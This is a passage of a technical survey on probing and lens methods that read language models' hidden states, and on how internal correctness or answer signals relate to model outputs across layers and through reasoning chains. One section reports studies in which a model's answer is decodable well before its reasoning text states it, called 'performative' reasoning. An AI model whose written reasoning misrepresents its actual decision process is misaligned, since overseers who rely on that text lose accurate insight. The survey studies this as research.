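Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. It uses no labels of true and false, so the tuned lens estimates what the model will write, whether or not that is true.

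A probe has its own weights and learns from labels, so it can find information that both lenses miss. Suppose a hidden state held only two numbers, and the readout's score for "True" minus its score for "False" were the first number. At some middle layer, true statements have the state (2, 1) and false ones have (2, −1). The logit lens gives "True" every time, while a probe that uses only the second number gets every statement right. The tuned lens will learn to use the second number if later layers use it to change the first, but otherwise using it wouldn't improve the lens's predictions.

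Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, point out that high accuracy with the logit lens implies that a probe could also be accurate, but an accurate probe doesn't imply an accurate lens. They consider success with the lens more meaningful, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction the model's readout uses. But the lens can only detect what an output word can express. After "260 × 30 = 7800", the next token may well be a full stop whether the step is right or wrong, so a researcher has no obvious word to look for with the lens and needs a probe to detect an error.

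### When late layers make the answer worse

Halawi and colleagues gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, followed by a new text to classify. The labels were all correct in some prompts and all wrong in others. The wrong labels were consistent, so every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive".

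In the early layers, the logit lens was about equally accurate with correct and wrong labels. Then the two curves split. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. From there on, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. The researchers call the fall "overthinking". The table compares the full models with versions that stop early (after layer 16 in GPT-J), averaged over 14 datasets:

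| Accuracy (%) | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, stopped early | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Stopping early raised GPT-J's score by about 10 points but raised the other two models' scores by only 3 and 1, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Much of the drop caused by wrong labels had also occurred by the middle of the network. When GPT-J stopped after layer 16, the wrong labels already lowered its score by 16 points, more than half of the full model's 28-point drop.

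In GPT-J, attention caused most of the remaining damage. Switching off only the late attention heads worked as well as removing the late layers, while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks hardly helped. Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples. If the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head attends to those labels when the model reads "beet", and makes "sport" more likely. Removing the five strongest such heads, about 1% of all heads, shrank the gap between correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9%. When only half of the labels were wrong, the reduction was 15.1%.

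Removing specific parts of the model changed what it wrote, which is good evidence that late layers can override a better earlier answer. Belrose and colleagues found the same rise and fall with the tuned lens in three models on which the logit lens doesn't work. But the late heads are copying a pattern in the prompt, and someone who labels 40 texts that way may want the model to follow it. The milk problem contains no such pattern, and nothing in it suggests multiplying by 30.

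### When late layers make it better

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from nearly the opposite assumption, that facts enter a model's predictions in the later layers. In their illustration, the question is about the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises towards the end. DoLa therefore scores each token by how much it gains:

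$$F(v) = \log \frac{p^{(N)}(v)}{p^{(M)}(v)}$$

$N$ is the final layer. For each token, the method chooses $M$ as the earlier layer, within a preset range, whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. It excludes candidate tokens whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" goes from 0.50 in an earlier layer to 0.45 in the final layer, while that of "Olympia" goes from 0.05 to 0.35. The ratios are 0.9 and 7, so if no other token passes the cutoff, DoLa gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.89. DoLa therefore ranks the right answer first, although the final layer ranks it second. A list of the final layer's top two tokens would also have included it.

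Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models. The gains on reasoning chains were small. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 10.8% to 10.5% for the smallest model and rose from 51.2% to 54.0% for the largest, while gains on StrategyQA ranged from 1 to 4 points. The gains were larger on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, where the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 points, partly because the models answered more often. With DoLa, the 33-billion-parameter model declined to answer only 8.2% of the time instead of 38.1%, but its answers were truthful less often (56.4% against 62.5%).

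The results of DoLa and of Halawi and colleagues are compatible, because late layers can help by adding a fact from the model's training or hurt by copying a false label from the prompt. Both groups tested models from the LLaMA family, and Halawi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B did better on prompts with wrong labels if it stopped after layer 19.

DoLa's premise also depends on the untrained logit lens. A rising probability for "Olympia" could mean that the late layers retrieve the fact. It could also mean that earlier layers already encode the fact in a form the lens can't decode, and that the late layers convert it.

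### Agreement between layers in a reasoning chain

In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B logic puzzles about invented creatures. They trained probes at every layer to predict, from the last token of each reasoning step, whether the statement in the question was true. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, but at the last two steps those on middle layers were more accurate than those on later layers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the later layers may not fully use or maintain the information computed in the middle layers.

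In the paper's main experiments, the model answered 51.7% of these puzzles correctly with a single chain, when guessing would give 50%. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a probe trained on the right answers could easily do better than the model.

Xie and colleagues also propose a confidence score that needs no training. At the position where the model gives its answer, they apply the logit lens to every layer and count how many layers agree with the final one:

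$$\text{IC} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\left[ \hat{y}^{(l)} = \hat{y}^{(L)} \right]$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ is the answer at layer $l$. The lens's bias is a problem here too. The second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the puzzle, so the researchers first adjusted each layer to give both answers equally often.

In one puzzle, the task is to decide whether Polly, a jompus, is amenable. Mistral-7B applied the rules correctly in one chain and concluded "False", with an agreement score of 0.875. In another chain, it invented the rule that jompuses are impuses and concluded "True", with a score of 0.656.

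To test whether the agreement score is useful, the researchers sampled 40 chains per question and weighted each chain's vote by its score. Averaged over four question sets, this beat a plain vote by 0.6 to 1.7 points, depending on the model. It beat weighting by a simple token-probability score, the gap in probability between the top two tokens at the answer, by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. With a second style of prompt, which breaks the question into smaller ones, the token-probability score was slightly better for three of the four models. Most of the agreement score's benefit was therefore available from the output probabilities.

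Agreement did better when the researchers used 500 labelled examples to learn a weight for each layer. It then beat a plain vote by 1.3 to 3.6 points across both prompt styles. Weights learned on the creature puzzles worked about as well on the other question sets, so some layers seem more informative than others.

A finding by Xie and colleagues may explain the disagreement. They found that middle layers attend most to the question and the reasoning steps, while the feed-forward components most closely aligned with the final answer cluster in later layers. But components that write in the form of the output would probably sit near the output anyway, so their position doesn't show that they discard anything.

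### Later results side by side

Several newer studies report how their results vary by layer. All but one were discussed earlier in this report. In the remaining one, *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted which multiple-choice answer a reasoning model would eventually give.

| Study | Model | Signal | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA models | Attention heads that separate correct from incorrect text | Middle layers |
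| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Patches that lead to the right answer | Layer 17 of 32 |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Patches that lead to the right answer | Layer 28 of 28 |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | First digit of the true sum | Last 4 or 5 of 26 layers |
| Goel and colleagues | Five Qwen and Llama variants | A planted error in the context | 39% to 64% of the way up |
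| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | The answer the model will give | Second half of the layers |

The signal lies mainly in the middle layers in only some of these rows. The rows also report different kinds of measurements, and several of the peaks are less distinct than they look.

Chen and colleagues measured the outputs of individual heads, which contain only what each head adds at its own layer. The hidden state is a running total of everything the layers have added. If the middle heads contribute most of the information about correctness, the final hidden state can still contain it. This fits their comparison on TruthfulQA, where a predictor using only the final layer did nearly as well as the one built from the best heads.

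The best layer for detecting planted errors depends on which tokens' hidden states the probe uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, Goel and colleagues found that it was layer 15 of 32 when they used the last token's hidden state (AUROC 0.993) and layer 31 when they averaged over all tokens (AUROC 0.997). For Qwen2.5-3B, they report the best layer as 22, 26 or 27 of 36 in different analyses, all with AUROCs above 0.99. When so many layers score nearly perfectly, a tiny difference in AUROC determines which one ranks first.

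The signal for planted errors also appears long before its peak. In the last-token probes, a single layer of computation raised the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.9. With averaging over tokens, the AUROC was already about 0.91 for Qwen2.5-3B at layer 0, where each token's vector comes straight from the lookup table, before any computation. Knowing which tokens the prompt contains, without their order, is apparently enough to detect most of the planted errors, though the middle layers improve on this.

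The patching results also need careful interpretation. In Llama, patches succeeded about equally often in the middle third of the network (31.4%) and the last third (30.0%). In Qwen, patches worked best at the final layer, layer 28, where 35.3% succeeded. No layer follows it, so the readout computes the next token directly from the patched state, and the patch can affect later text only through that token. If starting the answer with a different word is enough to reach the right result a third of the time, the patch is probably making the model reason in steps, and the peak at layer 28 is weak evidence of where the solution is.

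For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues' main text gives the range as the second half of the layers, but an appendix gives it as layers 20 to 60, which would start about a third of the way up. Their probes predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. The choice of token matters at least as much as the choice of layer. A probe that combined hidden states from many tokens predicted the model's answer 88.0% of the time at its best layer, while a linear probe on single tokens reached 31.9%, barely above chance. Probes also failed at most layers of two smaller models, which the researchers think may be due to a fault in training. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

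Even within one model and task, the relevant layer varies from example to example, so a single best layer is an average over easy and hard cases. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers it took before Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing. On all 11 tasks they report, the count tended to be higher for examples the model learned later in training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

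### Erased, or still there at the end?

When a model writes a wrong answer despite better information in its middle layers, late layers may have erased that information. Layers only add to the hidden state, so they can erase information only by adding something that cancels or swamps it. Alternatively, the information may have reached the final hidden state, but the readout may have failed to turn it into the right word.

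Falling logit-lens accuracy doesn't show which of these possibilities is correct. In the two-number example, suppose a late layer subtracts 3 from the first number and leaves the second alone. A true statement's state goes from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), so the model writes "False". The late layer has overridden the answer, but a probe that uses the second number works as well as before. The heads that Halawi and colleagues found could be doing something like this, because raising a false label's score needn't remove the information that it is false.

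A drop in probe accuracy, as in the creature puzzles, is better evidence of erasure, but it isn't conclusive. A late layer might store the same information in a shape that a linear probe can't read, like the circle of digits in Gemma 2.

The addition experiments show most clearly that late layers can retain information about the correct answer. Probes for the true digit did best in the last four or five layers, even on data where Gemma got half of the sums wrong. Chen and colleagues' final-layer predictor and Goel and colleagues' layer-31 probe also found their signals at or near the end of the network.

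To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test probes on the same wrong answers at every layer, including the last. If only the middle-layer probe succeeds, the signal is probably lost in the late layers. If the final-layer probe also succeeds, the signal is lost at the readout. The error score for the milk chain comes from layer 27 of 36, so on its own it is compatible with both explanations.

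## How does the internal estimate change during a long chain?

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a researcher can apply a probe at many points in a chain and follow how its output changes. The probe might predict the model's final answer, or it might predict whether a given answer is correct. Suppose a model writes 7800 for the milk problem, then "Wait, a week has 7 days", and finally answers 1820. Immediately after 7800, a perfect probe for the final answer would output 1820, and a perfect probe for correctness would mark 7800 as wrong.

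On easy questions, probes can often decode the model's final answer from the start of the chain, while on hard ones the answer tends to emerge as the model works. Probes can also predict whether the answer is correct, and they do this fairly well once the model has written an answer. Predictions from the first few tokens are less convincing because they may only reflect how hard the question is.

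### Scoring each answer as it appears

A long chain usually contains several answers, because the model rechecks its work or tries another method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, scored each answer separately. They split every chain into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to look for an answer in each chunk and compare it with the known solution. Chunks without an answer were merged into a neighbouring chunk that had one, so each final chunk had one answer, labelled correct or incorrect.

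The probe is a small neural network that takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of a chunk. The researchers also tried versions with no hidden units, which are linear probes, and these performed best in 15 of 24 combinations of model and question set. The models were Alibaba's QwQ-32B and five models that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems.

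The probes classified between 62% and 91% of the answers correctly. According to the paper's main text, every AUROC is above 0.7 and every calibration error below 0.1, but its tables include an AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic and calibration errors of up to 0.14 on AIME.

Some of the accuracies are less impressive than they look because correct and incorrect answers weren't equally common. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME, the probe was 85% accurate, but only 37% of the answers it marked correct were correct, and it identified only 38% of the correct answers. These figures imply that about 12% of the answers were correct, so marking every answer incorrect would have been about 88% accurate. The probe for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH was much better. It identified 92% of the correct answers, and a similar calculation suggests that it identified roughly three quarters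 of the incorrect ones.

The probes could often rank answers to new kinds of question, but their confidence scores became less reliable. With the Llama model, a probe trained on KnowLogic had an AUROC of 0.81 on AIME and a calibration error of 0.31.

Zhang and colleagues also applied probes to earlier paragraphs in each chunk, before the model had written the answer. For the Llama model on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower at the halfway mark and 5 points lower at 95%. About 77% of the answers in this model's training data were correct, so these accuracies don't show how much the early probes could detect. The AUROC also rose closer to the answer, and this is better evidence that the signal grows.

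A probe on the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains strengthens the signal. But the chat model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe presumably had about 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

### Predicting success from the first tokens

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's success on mathematics problems before it wrote anything. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two chat models that write short chains, and trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The model had solved exactly half of the problems in each set. The probes predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, depending on the model and the question set.

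The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone, and it reached 53.5% to 69.1%. The probes scored 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points higher, so much of what they predict seems to be available from the wording of the question.

The probe became more accurate with more of the chain only in some cases. For Llama on olympiad problems, its accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the last. For Mistral on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy rose from 67.4% with nine tenths of the chain written to 80.2% at the end. Mistral's failed attempts at these problems were easy to recognize because they often said that the question or its options might contain a mistake.

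*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* studies Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. Predictions from next-token entropy and text length, even combined, reached at most 0.59.

The probe performed worse later in the chain, but the set of problems had also changed by then, because easy problems end sooner and drop out of the comparison. Only 566 of the 1,500 chains reached a 512th token. The remaining problems were mostly hard ones, on which the probe had done worse from the start (an AUROC of 0.72 after four tokens, compared with 0.77 on easy problems). Within each group, its performance stayed nearly constant, so the overall fall isn't evidence that the hidden states lost information.

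Difficulty also explains much of the probe's early success. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting correctness from a problem's group alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe also worked within each group, but problems in the same group still vary in difficulty. Generation stopped at 512 tokens, so a probe could also do well by predicting which problems need a long solution.

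Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how difficulty enters the score. The AUROC over all chains is a weighted average of two others:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda \, \text{AUROC}_{\text{same problem}} + (1 - \lambda) \, \text{AUROC}_{\text{different problems}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both chains answer the same problem. With one chain per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and a high AUROC can come entirely from separating easy problems from hard ones. Bulut reconstructed a published experiment of this kind, using several chains per problem. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 over all chains, but only 0.496, about chance, when comparing only chains for the same problem.

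Bulut acknowledges that the result may differ where a model has just reached an answer. Zhang and colleagues read the hidden states at those points, but they don't report a comparison within problems, so problem difficulty may also explain part of their results.

Number puzzles allow a cleaner test because a program can check every step. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target and write out its search, including any backtracking. Early in the chain, probes predicted better than chance whether the final expression would be right. Their AUROC dipped slightly, then rose steadily to about 0.94 at the end.

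The researchers also labelled each state by whether the target was still reachable. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, starting with 6 × 75 = 450 keeps the target reachable, because 450 − (50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10) = 425, but the model may still fail from there. The directions for reachability and eventual success were most similar in the attention heads. Even there, their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so a probe for one is a poor substitute for a probe for the other.

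### Three ways to read the coming answer

Boppana and colleagues tracked the answer a model will give, right or wrong. They used the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

The paper compared three methods at many points in each chain. The first was a probe on the hidden states. The second, forced answering, cut the chain short, made the model start its final answer, and compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

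The probe had to combine many tokens to work, because probes on single tokens did barely better than chance. At an arbitrary point in a chain, the current token may belong to a definition or an aside, and its hidden state need not carry the answer. In its simplest form, a pooled probe gives each token so far a weight and adds up their contributions:

$$\text{scores} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i W h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

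Training adjusts $q$, which determines the weights $\alpha_i$, and $W$, which turns each hidden state into scores for the four options. If only a few tokens in a thousand contain information about the answer, the probe can give those tokens most of the weight. A pooled probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2% accuracy, about chance, so extra flexibility alone doesn't explain why pooling works.

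*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports a similar problem with single-token probes on Gemma 3 27B. In chains that averaged 260 tokens, probes for the correct answer stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the hidden state where the model had just reached an answer.

Probes near an answer can mislead in another way, because the hidden state there also encodes the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports probes of Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles, taken just before the model named an option that would not be its final answer. One probe identified the option about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

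This doesn't seem to explain the results on MMLU. When Han and colleagues used a pooled probe on Qwen3-8B's thinking about MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option in the text. In a comparison on 242 questions, the probe was 73.1% accurate before the model first mentioned its final answer.

### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering both predicted R1's final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the chain, while Gemini could not predict it from the text until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved at similar rates.

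Boppana and colleagues compare how fast a probe and the text reader improve over the chain. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% and the text reader's rises from 20% to 100%, the increases are 0.2 and 0.8, and the difference is 0.6. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. These are differences in slope rather than accuracy, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the text reader throughout would get a difference of zero.

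GPT-OSS fits the pattern less closely, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. The instructions to Gemini also widen the gap early in the chain. Gemini had to avoid solving the question itself and reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option, and an "N/A" can't match the model's final answer.

In one example, an MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% from the first step of R1's chain, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

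Forced answering, which uses the model's own output probabilities, revealed the coming answer early on MMLU, as the probe did. When the two disagreed near the start of R1's chains, forced answering predicted the final answer correctly more often. So on easy questions, the answer is available before the text states it, both in the hidden states and, if the model has to answer at once, in its token probabilities. This gap is between what the model has written and what it would answer, so it doesn't show that the readout loses the answer. On hard questions, the text and the decodable answer mostly develop together.

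The clearest cases of late answers are tasks that require counting. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), models had to count through a sequence of digits before giving a yes-or-no answer. Probes for that answer stayed around 50% accurate until the last count, then rose above 90%.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the type of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task. They cut chains after every sentence and forced an answer each time. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in many of Gemma 4's chains, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B's. But they excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found the biggest lag on easy questions of this kind, so excluding them may be why difficulty seemed to matter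 less.

They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the model still gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they changed 20% of those after the jump, it did so 95% of the time, so most of the later text had little effect on the answer.

### Early answers that are wrong

An early, stable signal of the model's coming answer can point to a wrong answer. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got 102 of the MMLU questions wrong. On these, the pooled probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, as expected of a probe trained on the model's answers. This probe could not be used to detect the mistakes, though a different one might have found signs of them.

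The estimate can also reach high confidence and then change. R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which would be right for Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 began discussing the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's estimate moved to another option. Stopping the chain when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

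A model's choice of action can also be decodable early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function. Their AUROC was above 0.9 before the first reasoning token, fell when the reasoning was about 5% complete, and was close to 1 by the end. More than 80% of the predictions at the start matched those at the end.

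The text might show when the estimate changes, if it does. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where a model backtracked, had a sudden insight or reconsidered an earlier point. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These chains contained about one such step in 50, compared with about one in 22 in the other chains. The difference was similar for GPT-OSS.

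According to the paper's abstract, such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the estimate. That wording is too strong for a twofold difference. Harder questions may also produce more turns and lower probe confidence.

The timing of reconsiderations relative to shifts in the estimate is even less clear. In R1's MMLU chains, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS's chains, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The patterns also changed with the number of steps the researchers counted, so a "wait" in the text isn't a reliable sign that the estimate has just moved.

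### Stopping early

Ending a chain once the answer stops changing would save tokens. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) estimates that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they first reached their final answer.

Boppana and colleagues report in their abstract that stopping early saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. In the main text, stopping R1 when the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both settings kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper doesn't explain why these figures differ from those in the abstract, but the choice of threshold may be the reason.

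Scalena and colleagues trained a pooled probe to detect when the answer had settled. On MATH problems with GPT-OSS-20B, one setting saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full chain's accuracy, while a stricter one saved 26% and kept 98%. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% with only 6% of tokens saved.

Zhang and colleagues stopped each chain when the probe's estimate that the latest answer was *correct* passed a threshold. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and gave an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full chains, a difference of about two problems. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Using the probe was also more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of answers, at 87.4% compared with about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens.

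Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. The token savings alone don't establish this, because a stopping rule can save tokens without any information about correctness. If the rule stops the model after its answer has settled, the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong. *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses such a rule, with a probe that predicts only whether the model has already produced its final answer.

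A correctness probe could raise accuracy above the full chain's by stopping the model at a correct answer it would later change, but Zhang and colleagues report no threshold that did so.

Training on correctness labels also doesn't guarantee that a probe learns correctness. *DyCon* (2026) describes a small network trained to recognize, from a model's hidden states, when the model first reached the right answer. The network was fairly accurate and saved many tokens, but analysis showed that it often responded to phrases such as "Final answer" and "In conclusion".

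## Why does information in the hidden states fail to reach the output?

Training teaches a language model to predict text, and much of what its hidden states contain makes little difference to the next token. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the loss at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

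The target $y_t$ is whatever the author wrote next. If a student multiplied by 30 where the problem called for 7, a model gets a lower loss by giving 30 a higher probability.

Information about correctness can still help with prediction, because most worked solutions are right and a mistake may be followed by a correction a few lines later. Training can therefore produce hidden states that track correctness, but it rewards using them only where they improve the prediction. After "260 × 30 =", a text will nearly always continue with 7800, whether or not 30 was the right number to multiply by. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for changing its probabilities at that point, even if its hidden states mark the step as wrong.

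Reasoning models go through further training that rewards correct final answers, which ties their output more closely to an answer key. But a chain of reasoning that contains a wrong step and still reaches the correct answer gets the same reward as a sound one, and the key itself can be wrong.

### Two numbers and one readout

Suppose the hidden state just before the multiplier in the milk problem held only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the wording resembles problems about monthly totals. The second is 1 if the question asks about a week and −1 if it asks about a month. The state is (2, 1), and the vocabulary contains only "30" and "7".

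If the hidden state is (2, 1) and the readout's rows for "30" and "7" are (1, 0) and (0, 0), the tokens' scores are 2 and 0. The model therefore gives "30" a probability of 0.88. A probe with the weights (0, 3) uses only the second number in the hidden state and gives "the question asks about a week" a score of 0.95. Changing that number to −1 would reduce the probe's score to 0.05 without changing the token probabilities, because the readout multiplies it by 0 for both tokens.

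Real hidden states have far more room for this. The difference between the scores of two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their rows in the readout matrix. Only one direction in the hidden state affects this comparison. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, which leaves 2,047 independent directions that have no effect on the choice between the two tokens, though they can affect other tokens.

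Training can bring the two directions together. If the next token in the text is $y$, one step of training with learning rate $\eta$ changes each row of the readout by

$$\Delta w_v = \eta \left( \mathbb{1}[v = y] - p(v) \right) h$$

In the example, suppose the text continues with "7" and $\eta$ is 0.1. The row for "7" moves to about (0.18, 0.09) and the row for "30" to (0.82, −0.09), so the second number now has a small influence. If "7" usually follows when the second number is 1 and "30" when it is −1, these changes add up over many steps. But if "30" follows equally often in both cases, the changes to the second weight cancel out, and the second number still has no influence on the readout.

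*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a delay in Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from throughout training. The paper used sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe on the final hidden state could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by training step 512, about 0.4% of the way through. At that point, the model's choice between the verb forms was still at chance. Replacing its readout with one from another intermediate snapshot didn't help.

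The gap between the hidden states and the output mostly closed later in training. In experiments with 31-million-parameter models, it closed sooner when the researchers let the readout learn faster, though the final loss hardly changed. A slow readout is therefore a poor explanation for the mistakes of a fully trained model. But whether a subject is singular or plural directly determines the form of the next verb, so training keeps pushing the readout to use that information. Training pushes less for a property like "this step is wrong", which often leaves the next token unchanged, so the gap might persist. He et al. didn't test such properties.

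A hidden state may contain information that its own readout doesn't use, partly because later positions can use it. Attention heads at later positions read the hidden states of earlier tokens, so a model may store something at one token because it helps predict a word fifty tokens later. Since layers only add to the hidden state, that information can still be there in the final layer, and some of what a probe finds may be information for predicting later tokens.

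Conversely, a signal can influence the output even when probes fail to detect it. Subhnil and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nadaf in which adding certain vectors to the hidden states steered a model's answers in 5 of 72 task-model combinations where two lenses and a small neural probe had all failed to decode the answer.

### Available information and used information

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much of the information in a hidden state the output uses. In their main task, the model has to recall a word from the prompt. For example, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", in that order and with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. There are about 50 possible words, so guessing is right about 2% of the time. Each word is a single token, so the right answer can't rank below a wrong one merely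 because its probability is split among several wordings.

Let $V$ be the right word, $H$ the final hidden state and $Y$ the candidate the model scores highest. The available information is the mutual information $I(V;H)$, which is how much one could learn about the right word from the hidden state. The used information is $I(V;Y)$, which is how much one could learn from the model's choice alone. The model computes $Y$ from $H$, so the used information can't exceed the available information. The fraction that reaches the output is $I(V;Y)/I(V;H)$.

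Fano's inequality connects used information to the error rate $\varepsilon$. With $M$ equally likely words,

$$I(V;Y) \geq \log M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log(M-1)$$

where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. With 50 words, naming the right one every time takes log 50 = 3.91 nats.

With 256 tokens of filler after each key, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word first among the candidates in 25.5% of trials. That accuracy gives a bound of 3.91 − 0.57 − 2.90, or about 0.44 nats (0.45 in the paper). On trials where the model wrote a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final hidden state identified the right word 73.9% of the time. For the probe's accuracy, the same formula gives 3.91 − 0.57 − 1.02 = 2.32 nats, about five times as much.

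| Task | Filler tokens | Model ranks the right word first | Probe, when the model wrote a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of KEY1 | 256 | 25.5% | 73.9% |
| Value of KEY1 | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
| First of several values of one key | 256 | 7.4% | 35.4% |
| First of several values of one key | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues treat the figure of 2.32 nats as a rough guide rather than a proven bound, because the formula assumes that all 50 words are equally likely. That assumption may no longer hold once they keep only the trials that the model got wrong.

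The figure for used information has a different weakness. It is a minimum, so a low figure doesn't show that the output used little information. For example, a model that always named the word alphabetically after the right one would be wrong every time, but anyone who spotted the pattern could work out the right word from its answers. In this experiment, the wrong answer was probably often the competing word ("banana" in the example). If the researchers chose that word at random, it reveals almost nothing about the right one, and the true value should be close to the minimum.

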